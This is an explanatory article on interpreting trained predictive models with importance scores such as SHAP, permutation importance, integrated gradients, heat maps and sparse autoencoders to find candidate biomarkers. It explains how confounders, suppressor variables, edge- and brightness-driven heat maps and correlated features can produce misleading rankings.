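# Discovering new predictive features by interpreting trained models, and telling real ones from spurious ones

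## How importance scores turn a trained model into a source of candidate markers

A predictive model is a program that estimates an outcome, such as a diagnosis or a death within a year, from measured features, such as a gene's activity, a region of an image or the length of a DNA fragment. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its estimates fit a large set of recorded cases. The people who train it usually do not choose which features it relies on, so it can depend on a pattern that no specialist has described. To find such patterns, researchers compute importance scores, which measure how much the model's output depends on each feature. A feature with a high score can become a candidate marker, a proposed but unconfirmed sign of the outcome in the world.

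### The retinal photographs of 2018

Many eye doctors took notice when neural networks learned to predict a patient's sex from photographs of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue and blood vessels at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017; published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, as well as sex. They tested the networks on held-out data, meaning data that play no part in training the model or in choosing the hypotheses: 12,026 patients from UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. For sex, the AUROC was 0.97 in both groups. The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative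 one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given photographs of one random woman and one random man, the network would sort the pair correctly about 97 times in 100.

Eye doctors cannot tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph. They have looked at retinas since the mid-nineteenth century, but Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) report in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that clinicians know of no distinct difference between male and female ones.

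To find out what the network had picked up, Poplin and colleagues trained additional networks with soft attention, a technique that produces a heat map of the image regions that contribute most to a prediction. Three eye doctors, who did not know which outcome each map was for, recorded the features highlighted in 100 maps per outcome. In the maps for sex, they marked the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78%, blood vessels in 71% and "nonspecific features" in 50%. A highlighted disc does not show which of its properties, such as size, shape, colour or vessels, differs between the sexes. The maps also came from smaller and weaker networks than the ones that reached 0.97, so the two sets of networks may have relied on different patterns. In Google's announcement of the study, *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision*, Peng (2018) still suggested that it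 "may represent a new method of scientific discovery", with heat maps as a source of hypotheses.

In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) collected guesses from their co-workers about which features of a retinal photograph reveal a person's sex. The guesses ranged from the distance between the optic disc and the centre of vision to traces of mascara. The team trained their own network, which classified the sex correctly in 82.9% of photographs, and used it to test some of the guesses. One guess was that the random switching-off of one X chromosome in each of a woman's cells leaves a visible mosaic in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and therefore no such mosaic. The team dropped the idea after the network classified 33 of 36 people with the syndrome as female.

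The researchers got a better lead from occlusion, in which they covered each part of a photograph in turn with a grey square and recorded how much the output changed. In 80% of 120 photographs, the output changed strongly when the square was around the optic disc. After examining hundreds of photographs by eye, the team chose the angle between blood vessels that branch out from the disc as a candidate marker. They then taught the rule to 210 people in an online quiz, who averaged 54% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. People may misjudge angles that software would measure well, so the quiz result somewhat understates the angle's predictive value, but much of what the network used remained unidentified.

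The prediction of sex from retinal photographs has replicated better than the explanations for it. Korot and colleagues trained a network with an automated tool that needs no programming and reached an AUROC of 0.93 on UK Biobank. On 252 photographs taken with a different camera at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, the network was 78.6% accurate overall and 85.4% accurate in eyes without disease at the centre of the retina. A later study of sex differences in the retina tested specific candidate markers on new photographs.

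### The main importance scores

Some scores apply to a single case and help explain, for instance, why the model gave one patient a high risk. Others measure a feature's importance across all cases, often as an average of its single-case scores. In the formulas below, F is the model's output and x₁ to xₙ are the values of the n features in one case.

Permutation importance is the simplest to compute. Leo Breiman proposed it in 2001 for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. The analyst takes one feature, shuffles its values among the cases, and measures how much worse the predictions become. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as a ratio:

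reliance on a feature = average error with the feature shuffled ÷ average error with the feature intact

Shuffling a feature's values keeps their distribution but breaks their link to the outcome. The ratio is the model's error after shuffling divided by its error before, so a ratio of 1 means the error didn't change and a ratio of 2 means it doubled.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to models under the name SHAP. Let v(S) be the output one would expect from the model if one knew only the features in a set S, and let s be the number of features in that set. The score of feature i is

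φᵢ = sum, over every set S that lacks i, of s! (n − s − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

The score for feature i is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. The scores for a case add up exactly to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. If the model is a weighted sum of features that are independent of one another, the score is wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight and xᵢ is its value. The number of sets of features to evaluate doubles with each added feature, so software uses sampling and other approximations. Many of these approximations also assume that the features are independent, which is seldom true in biology.

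A photograph has far too many pixels for that kind of bookkeeping, and here gradients help. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when one nudges feature i, and a neural network's software can compute it for all features in a single backward pass. Gradient times input is the product:

score of i = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Multiplying a feature's gradient by its value estimates how much the output would change if the feature were set to zero and the model were linear. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model of future capital, 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The gradient correctly ranks the second investment higher for sensitivity, at 10 against 1.05. If somebody put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, gradient × input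 correctly ranks the first higher for contribution, at 105,000 against 10,000.

Gradient times input can miss important features because real networks are nonlinear. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple example in which the output rises as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays constant. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of zero, although x is the only thing that raised the output. The same weakness appeared when Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, trained a network to recognise artificial DNA sequences that contained both GATA and CAGATG. Gradient times input missed GATA, which the researchers had planted themselves.

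Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The analyst picks a neutral baseline b, such as a black image, moves from it to the actual case in a straight line, and averages the gradients met on the way:

score of i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the ceiling example, the output rises with a slope of 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and is flat over the second half. The average slope is therefore ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full change in output. As with SHAP, the scores sum to the output for the case minus the output for the baseline.

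Two well-founded methods can still disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is zero for both, and the input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer integrated gradients, their own method, on other grounds, but concede that the choice here is somewhat subjective. A ranking of features therefore depends on how the method defines credit as well as on the model.

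Grad-CAM is the usual source of heat maps for photographs. It applies to convolutional networks, which build up internal maps A₁, A₂ and so on, each a grid with high values wherever one learned pattern occurs in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each map by how strongly it pushes the output, and add them up:

wₖ = average of ∂F/∂Aₖ over all cells of the grid

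heat map = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …, with negative values set to zero

The resulting map is bright where patterns that favour the predicted class occur, but it is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers about half a percent of the image. Such a map can single out an optic disc but not the angle of a vessel. Occlusion, the covering-up method that Dieck and colleagues used, needs no gradients, but it is slow, and Ancona and colleagues show that its map changes with the size of the covering square.

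### Sparse autoencoders, and credit for patterns instead of places

Every score so far assigns credit to pieces of the input. That is enough for a table of blood tests, where each column already has a name, but a pixel is identified only by its position. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on models of the electrocardiogram, points out that heat maps show where a prediction gets its evidence but not which reusable concepts the model has learned. It also notes that the older alternative, searching the model's interior for a given concept, requires a list of concepts in advance, so it can't be used to find undiscovered ones.

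Researchers therefore look at the network's internal activity, the long list of numbers that it computes between input and output. A single number in that list tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few active components, many of which people can name. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition of an activity h as

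h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + d + e

Each v is a fixed direction learned by the autoencoder, each c is how active that component is for the current input, d is a constant, and e is the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training keeps both the size of e and the sum of the activities c small. Keeping the sum small drives most activities to zero, so only a handful of components are active for any one input. In a small language model, Marks and colleagues gave the autoencoder 64 times as many components as h has numbers. Even so, e accounted for 1 to 15% of the variation in h, and any patterns in e are left unnamed.

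To name a component, people or language models look at the inputs that activate it most. To find out whether the prediction depends on it, Marks and colleagues ask how the output would change if one set the component to zero, and estimate the answer with a gradient:

change in output ≈ −cᵢ × ∂F/∂cᵢ

This is gradient times input again, with the sign reversed and a component in place of a pixel. The paper also uses a version of integrated gradients that averages the gradient at ten points along the path. Compared with the measured effects of changing components, the single-gradient estimates were good in most of the network but too low in the early layers, where the averaged version did better.

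In one of their experiments, such credit was accurate enough to act on. They trained a text classifier to tell professors from nurses, using examples in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. People then read through the credited components and deleted those that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5% and agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance, so the deleted components did carry the gender signal that their names suggested.

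Medical and biological versions came soon after. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders on the internal activity of two image models, using 909,873 CT and MRI images. Ten components recovered up to 87.8% of the performance on later tasks. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies autoencoders to foundation models of clinical data and tests the components' value for discovery. Foundation models are large models that learn from broad collections of data and then serve many purposes. According to the overview in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), components in models of single cells match known pathways and marker genes.

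Those matches suggest that the method works, but they are the least useful output for finding something new. A component that matches a textbook concept is easy to name, but one that corresponds to an unknown sign of disease has no textbook entry to match, so at first it looks much like a component that responds to noise.

### Four claims behind one high score

"The model ranks potassium first" describes a computation, but readers often take it as a claim about a disease. An invented example shows how different the two can be.

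A specialist clinic supplies blood from 500 patients with a certain disease, and a blood bank supplies blood from 500 healthy donors. At the clinic the tubes stand overnight before analysis, and potassium leaks out of the blood cells while they stand. As a result 450 of the patients' tubes show high potassium, against 50 of the donors'. A model trained on these thousand tubes classifies every tube with high potassium as diseased and ignores everything else. It is right 900 times, with an AUROC of 0.90. If one shuffles the potassium values, the error goes from 10% to about 50%, a reliance of 5. SHAP assigns potassium the whole of every prediction. A reader could draw four conclusions from this:

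- The model uses the feature. That is true, and the scores have measured it correctly.
- The feature is associated with the outcome in the population. It is not. When a laboratory analyses everybody's blood at once, high potassium is equally common in the sick and the healthy.
- The association is new and adds to known predictors. There is no association to add, and laboratories have known about leaking tubes for decades.
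- Changing the feature changes the outcome. The potassium rose after the blood had left the body, so a drug that lowers it would do nothing to the disease.

The place of collection is a confounder here, a third factor that influences both a feature and the outcome, or how both are recorded, and so links them. Held-out data may not expose it. If the analyst had set aside 200 of the thousand tubes before training, the model would have scored about 0.90 on those too, because they had stood overnight like the rest. A model can also produce such a result without a confounder, by using a feature only to remove noise from another one. Statisticians call a feature used this way a suppressor.

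Fisher and colleagues chose the term "model reliance" over "importance" to keep the first of these claims separate from conclusions about the population. The other three each need their own evidence, and one can be true when another is false. Poplin and colleagues had a network predict heart attacks, strokes and similar events within five years from the retinal photograph alone. It reached an AUROC of 0.70, so the photographs do contain information about the outcome. SCORE, a European risk calculator that uses ordinary clinical data, reached 0.72, both alone and combined with the network. By this measure, the photograph added nothing to what doctors can already calculate. However, only 105 patients had an event, and the margin of error ran from 0.67 to 0.76, so a modest gain could have been missed.

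A feature can be a useful marker even if changing it would not change the outcome. For example, the angle of a blood vessel in the eye could be a good sign of a person's sex, though bending the vessel would not change their sex. A screening test can rely on this kind of association, but a drug target must affect the outcome.

### From a score to a confirmed marker

Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, lays out the general procedure. Researchers train a model that predicts better than existing knowledge allows, extract the data on which it relies, and compare these with what experts would have used. Where the two agree, there is nothing new. Where they differ, experts try to work out why, and their explanation is a hypothesis for further study. Mengaldo assumes at the outset that the model has learned something real about the phenomenon, and warns that the patterns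 may be spurious. In the potassium example the assumption fails while every other part of the procedure runs smoothly, so most of the work lies in checking it:

1. Confirm on held-out data that the model predicts the outcome. The scores of a model that does not predict have little to offer.
2. Compute the scores and draw up a shortlist. Tideman, Migas and colleagues (2021), in *Automated biomarker candidate discovery in imaging mass spectrometry data*, used SHAP in this way to reduce the many molecules measured in slices of rat kidney and whole mouse pups to a few "biomarker candidates", and they say plainly that these need further study and validation.
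3. Check that the model does depend on the shortlisted features. Gradients are estimates that hold close to the case at hand, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends following them up by deleting or replacing the component in question. Retrain the model too, and see whether the same features return.
4. Turn each candidate into something that one can measure without the model. The interpretability company Goodfire studied how Pleiades, a model of DNA and its chemical marks, detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The study suggested that the lengths of the fragments mattered. Goodfire then trained a simple model on fragment lengths and nothing else, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78.
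5. Compare the candidate with existing knowledge, to learn whether it is new and whether a mechanism could explain it.
6. Test the association on data that had no part in suggesting it, and allow for the number of candidates tried. With a hundred candidates, some will pass by luck.
7. Repeat the test in an external cohort, a group of cases collected by other people, at another place or by another procedure. Adjust for likely confounders, and measure what the candidate adds to the predictors that doctors already have.
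8. If the claim is that the feature causes the outcome, change the feature in an experiment and see whether the outcome follows.

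## Why a feature can score high without being related to the outcome

A feature can score high even when it has no association with the outcome in the training data. This differs from the potassium example, where high potassium was associated with disease in the thousand tubes used to train the model. It happens when a model uses the feature to cancel noise in another feature. It also happens with photographs, because some scores depend more on the picture's brightness and edges than on what the model has learned.

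### A feature that only cancels noise

Suppose that S is the outcome and N is noise that has nothing to do with it. Both have an average of zero and a variance of 1. A model receives two features:

X₁ = S + N

X₂ = N

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues give an example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up the brain signal and a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the disturbance.

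The best predictor is X₁ − X₂, which equals S exactly. X₂ therefore gets a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight of X₁, even though X₂ has zero covariance with S. With X₂ alone, the best prediction is always the average of S, and the mean squared error is 1. With X₁ alone the error falls to 0.5, and with both features it falls to 0. X₂ is a suppressor, meaning that it improves the prediction only by removing noise from X₁.

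Permutation importance gives X₂, the heartbeat sensor, a substantial score. Shuffling X₂ replaces N with the noise N′ from another case, so the prediction becomes S + N − N′. This differs from S by N − N′, which raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2. Shuffling X₁, the sensor that carries the brain signal, changes the prediction to S′ + N′ − N. The difference from S then has four independent terms, each with a variance of 1, so the mean squared error rises to 4. By this measure, the heartbeat sensor is half as important as the sensor that carries the brain signal.

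Other scores also give X₂ a nonzero value. SHAP in its usual form, which treats the features as independent, assigns x₁ to X₁ and −x₂ to X₂, as does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. If SHAP instead accounts for the dependence between the features, and S and N follow normal distributions, the score of X₂ is x₁/4 − x₂/2.

A suppressor can even rank above the feature whose noise it cancels. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ in the first channel but not in the second. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the second has 0.04, and the best combination of the two has 0.92. That combination gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not remove the suppressor.

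*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a good model compares each patient's reading with what is normal at that age. The model therefore gives age a weight, and a reader of the scores could wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in the old or in the young.

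### Correcting the weights of a linear model

The weights of a linear model tell how to extract the outcome from the features. Someone looking for markers wants the reverse, namely how strongly the outcome shows up in each feature. Haufe and colleagues derived a conversion from one to the other. Let w be the list of weights and Σ the covariance matrix of the features, a table with each feature's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between features elsewhere. The corrected scores are

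a = Σw ÷ variance of the model's output

In the example, X₁ has a variance of 2, X₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The output is S, with a variance of 1. This gives

score of X₁ = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

score of X₂ = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The corrected scores are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. The product Σw is the covariance of each feature with the model's output, and the output no longer contains N.

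Haufe and colleagues also tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each, where they knew which channels carried the signal. The raw weights of three classifiers correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 to 0.76, and the corrected weights at 0.96 to 0.99. The raw weights included a patch of large values in a corner of the grid that had no signal. The patch recurred across repetitions and would have passed a significance test, so stability across repetitions doesn't rule out a suppressor. Penalties that push most weights to zero didn't remove the patch.

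Brain researchers use the correction today. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses a standard software package to apply it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, because raw weights can be large in places that have no relevant signal.

The correction assumes a linear model and treats each feature as a multiple of the model's output plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with that output. It also depends on how well the model has isolated the outcome. Suppose training stopped too early and produced X₁ − ½X₂. The output is then S + ½N, which still contains some noise, and the corrected score of X₂ is 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4. Imperfect models like this are normal when there are few patients and many features. The correction also doesn't help against confounders. Potassium varied with the model's output in the thousand tubes, so it would keep its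 high score.

Haufe and colleagues point out that when a linear model is fitted by ordinary least squares, the standard method, their correction gives the same ranking as analysing each feature separately. Least squares sets the weights to Σ⁻¹ × the covariance of the features with the outcome, so multiplying the weights by Σ leaves only that covariance, apart from scaling. It can be computed without any model. A model can contribute more to the search when it is non-linear or finds combinations of features, but the simple correction no longer applies in those cases.

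### Non-linear models and features that work in pairs

The problem affects most of the common methods. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what each method returns on a two-feature problem much like the one above, with an adjustable correlation between the noise in the two features. Permutation importance, both forms of SHAP and integrated gradients gave the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise was correlated. So did LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a linear model to the original model's outputs for slightly altered copies of the case.

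A few methods gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero, including the Haufe correction and the M-plot. The M-plot shows the model's average output across the real cases that share a given value of the feature. For X₂ in the worked example, that average is always zero because the average S is the same whether the heartbeat is strong or weak. The successful methods all use the correlations in the training data, which most of the other methods ignore.

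It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier simulation study, found the same weakness in many methods, but reports that the effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and may vary greatly between fields. Wilming and colleagues add that a real suppressor is usually at least slightly correlated with the outcome, so nobody can say exactly what its correct score would be.

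For non-linear models the evidence comes mainly from artificial images. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) trained networks to classify images of T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds, so they knew which pixels mattered. In some sets they smoothed the noise, which made background pixels resemble their neighbours inside the block, and a network could use them to reduce the noise in the block's pixels. They tested sixteen scoring methods on three types of network. Popular methods were often no better at finding the block than random scores or an edge filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using the model. Scores for the same problem also differed greatly between types of network.

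Requiring every high-scoring feature to be associated with the outcome on its own excludes suppressors, but it can also exclude real discoveries. Wilming and colleagues use this requirement as their working definition of importance. Suppose that a disease occurs when exactly one of two genes is active, and that each gene is active in half of all people, independently of the other. Each gene is then active equally often in sick and healthy people, so a test of one feature at a time rejects both, although together they determine the disease completely. Checking whether the features are related to each other helps to tell such a pair from a suppressor, because the two genes are independent and a suppressor must be related to the feature whose noise it removes.

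Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tried to keep such pairs and still remove suppressors. Their test problem has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a noise term d. The features are

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

and the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. A model can recover the product s₁s₂ as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), with x₃ as a suppressor. The gradient of this expression is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). For a case with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1 it is (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor gets twice the score of either real feature.

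Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear approximation to the model around one case. It then applies the idea of the Haufe correction by measuring how each feature relates to the approximation's output across nearby training cases. In the example, this gives scores of (−1, 1, 0), so the two features that work as a pair keep their scores and x₃ drops to zero. On test images like those of *XAI-TRIS*, PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods on the non-linear problems, although edge filters matched or beat it when the blocks could move and rotate over smoothed noise. It needs enough training cases near the one under study, and inputs that line up with each other, such as standardised brain scans rather than everyday photographs. Its developers still call such maps suggestive rather than definitive.

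### Watermarks on cats and dogs

A suppressor at least contributes to the prediction. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether heat maps reflect what a network has learned at all. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a strong hint of the class. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. The team trained networks on each version and tested all of them on all three. The results, as AUROC, were:

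| Watermark in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: equal on both | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Equal on both | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in one dataset because of how the data was produced but fails elsewhere. Their score was highest, at 0.92, when the watermark was associated with dogs, and fell to 0.79 when it no longer was. The networks in the second row were trained on just as many watermarks and did equally well on every test.

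Clark and colleagues tested whether heat maps separate the first group of networks from the second, as the maps should if they show what a network has learned. They computed maps with five methods: integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, deconvolution, and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the pixels. They divided the average score inside the watermark area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 1 for photographs without a watermark and about 2 for the same photographs with one. This held for all five methods and all three kinds of training, including networks trained only on photographs without watermarks.

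Across all the networks, whether the test photograph had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio (R²), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had appeared with dogs in training, or equally with both animals, explained 2% to 3%. This second effect was consistent in direction but far too small to see in a single map. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge filter, and the ratio for the filter's output rose in the same way when a watermark was present.

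To find out what drove the scores, the team reversed the usual colour encoding, storing dark pixels as high numbers and bright ones as low numbers. The pictures held the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before. Yet the gradient-based version of SHAP and one variant of relevance propagation now gave watermarked areas less importance instead of more, and integrated gradients did so for two of the three kinds of training. The formula for integrated gradients multiplies by a pixel's distance from the baseline, which may explain the change. If the baseline is zero and zero means black, a bright pixel gets a large multiplier regardless of how the network uses it. Deconvolution and the other variant of relevance propagation still gave the watermark more importance, probably because of its sharp edges.

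A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles instead. The AUROC of networks that had learned to rely on brightness fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness stopped being informative. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The scores from the fifth, deconvolution, responded to the change only in networks for which brightness had been informative.

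Clark and colleagues found that relevance propagation highlights a watermark whether or not it is related to the class. This casts doubt on a well-known result from 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues used the method with the same settings on an image classifier that told horses from cars. It highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other, and many people took this as proof that heat maps can expose shortcuts. The shortcut may well have been real, but the evidence for it was the watermark's uneven spread between the classes, since the method would have highlighted a harmless watermark too.

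The study tested only one common type of network, with each method's default settings. It did not measure how much importance went to the animals themselves, which may have received as much as the watermark or more. It also ignored whether scores were positive or negative. Signed scores might separate the networks better, since only one group had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog. Still, most people who read heat maps look for bright areas, and in this experiment those areas revealed little about what the network had learned. The same could happen with a retinal photograph, where the optic disc is usually the brightest structure. Dieck and colleagues' covering-up test is less exposed to this problem because it measures a change in the output, although a grey square changes the picture more when it covers a bright disc than when it is placed elsewhere.

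### Is a score wrong if it describes the model correctly?

The high score for X₂ is arguably correct. An importance score is supposed to describe the model, and the model does compute X₁ − X₂, so its predictions get worse if the second sensor is unplugged. Gjølbye and colleagues accept part of this argument. Their method, PatternLocal, relates the features to the model's output rather than to the true outcome, because otherwise it would explain the task instead of the model.

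The objection is sound for the people who run the model, because they need to know that the second sensor must keep working. The score is much less helpful to a researcher looking for markers, because X₂ would get an AUROC of 0.5 if tested as a marker. It is useful only if the researcher then finds out what X₂ does in the model and learns that the candidate should be X₁ with X₂ subtracted. In the medical case, that would be blood pressure adjusted for age, which could be a better marker than blood pressure alone.

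Even saying that the model "uses" X₂ can be misleading. When the heartbeat gets stronger, both sensors rise by the same amount and the model's output doesn't change. The output changes only if someone changes X₂ without changing X₁, as shuffling does, and the heartbeat never causes such a change. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives a similar example in which the model's output is statistically independent of a feature with a sizable weight.

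The objection applies to only part of the watermark results. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when watermarks appeared, at 0.87 instead of 0.90, so a high score for the watermark in those networks may reflect a real disturbance. But the networks that had learned the shortcut behaved very differently from those that had not. If the scores described the networks faithfully, they should have differed too, but they were nearly the same.

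Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, tested the scores on medical data. They transformed the Pima dataset, a standard collection of diabetes records with eight features, so that age was uncorrelated with diabetes. The transformation compresses the eight features into seven, discarding the information about age. When they then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, SHAP and LIME both still gave age some weight. This is probably because, as with X₁ − X₂, other measurements vary with age, so the model has to subtract age from them to keep its output free of age, and that subtraction shows up as a weight.

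Rawal and colleagues' method, Rule of Thumb, gave age almost no importance. It hides random sets of features and learns how much each known value should change a guess about the model's output. However, Rawal and colleagues designed the test themselves and used only one dataset, and their method does not solve the problem in general. In the worked example, with normally distributed S and N and each feature hidden half the time, its formula gives X₁ a weight of 4/7 and X₂ a weight of −2/7, so the suppressor's weight is still half the size of the real feature's.

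Researchers use these scores to propose hypotheses. Rawal and colleagues searched 1,151 articles on explainable AI and science and found 56 that did so, a number they regard as a minimum. Of the 56, 39 relied on SHAP. A SHAP ranking doesn't show whether a proposed feature is associated with the outcome or only removes noise from another feature. To find out, researchers have to compare the feature with the outcome directly in the data, first alone and then together with the features it is related to.

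## Correlated features and rankings that change when the model is retrained

Suppose that a dataset contains the same measurement twice, in columns x₁ and x₂, and that the outcome y equals both of them. All three have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then every model of the form

a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

predicts the outcome perfectly, whatever the value of a. Nothing in the data favours one value over another, so the a that comes out of training can depend on accidents such as the random starting point.

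The importance scores do depend on a. Shuffling x₁ gives each case the value x₁′ of another case, which changes the prediction by a(x₁′ − x₁). Since x₁′ − x₁ has a variance of 2, the mean squared error rises from 0 to 2a². As a runs from 0 to 1, the permutation importance of x₁ goes from 0 to 2 and that of x₂ from 2 to 0. If two researchers train the same kind of model on the same data, one could find that only x₁ has any importance and the other that only x₂ does.

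Removing a column and refitting the model gives a third result. Without x₁, the new model uses x₂, and the error stays at 0. The same happens without x₂. By this measure neither column matters, although either one completely determines the outcome.

### Marginal and conditional importance

Ordinary permutation importance is marginal, meaning it replaces a feature's values with draws from the feature's overall distribution, regardless of the other features. Conditional importance draws only values that are plausible given the other features. In the example, the only plausible value of x₁ is the value of x₂, so a conditional shuffle changes nothing and both columns score 0.

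The agreement with drop-and-refit is no coincidence. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, show that for squared error both methods measure the same quantity, once one halves the permutation score:

conditional importance of feature j = average of Var(best prediction from all features | all features except j)

This is how much the best prediction still varies once the other features are known. A hospital deciding whether to add a blood test to its routine panel needs this number. A researcher looking for markers may instead want to know which measurements carry information about the outcome, including information that other measurements also carry.

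Du and colleagues designed their own score for shared information. It converts the features into independent ones, scores those, and uses the results to score the original features. Suppose that y equals x₁ and that x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, all normally distributed. Conditional importance is 0.19 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, while the shared-information scores are 0.595 and 0.405. The shared-information scores are useful to someone who can only measure x₂ and wants to know whether it would do as a substitute for x₁, but they would mislead someone choosing which of the two to target with a drug.

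### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP requires the same choice, because there are two ways to fill in the features that are still unknown. The interventional version fills them in at random, regardless of the known ones, while the observational version fills in values that tend to occur with the known ones. In the example with two identical columns, the interventional version credits a·x₁ to the first column and (1 − a)·x₂ to the second. The observational version credits half the output to each column, whatever the value of a.

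Critics object that the observational version can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, and that the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using data on 25,535 Americans. Body mass index was not in the model, so its interventional score was zero, but its observational score was nonzero because it is correlated with features the model used.

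They then tried both versions on two tasks. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much more with the interventional ranking. The second task used real gene activity from patients with leukaemia and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, so it tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

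The loan test measured success by the model's own output, which favours a score that describes the model. The gene test is closer to a search for markers, though its drug response was artificial and simple. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also recommends interventional scores for explaining a model and observational ones for exploring relationships in the data. Chen and colleagues also mention a simpler option for gene studies, replacing the lasso with an elastic net. Its penalty spreads weight across correlated genes, so the whole group gets credit even with interventional scores.

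### Scores based on impossible inputs

Marginal scores have a further problem when features are correlated. If one shuffles the ages in a table of children but not the heights, some two-year-olds will be listed as 1.80 metres tall. The training data contains no such children, so the model's output for these rows is more or less arbitrary, and the resulting errors count towards the importance of age.

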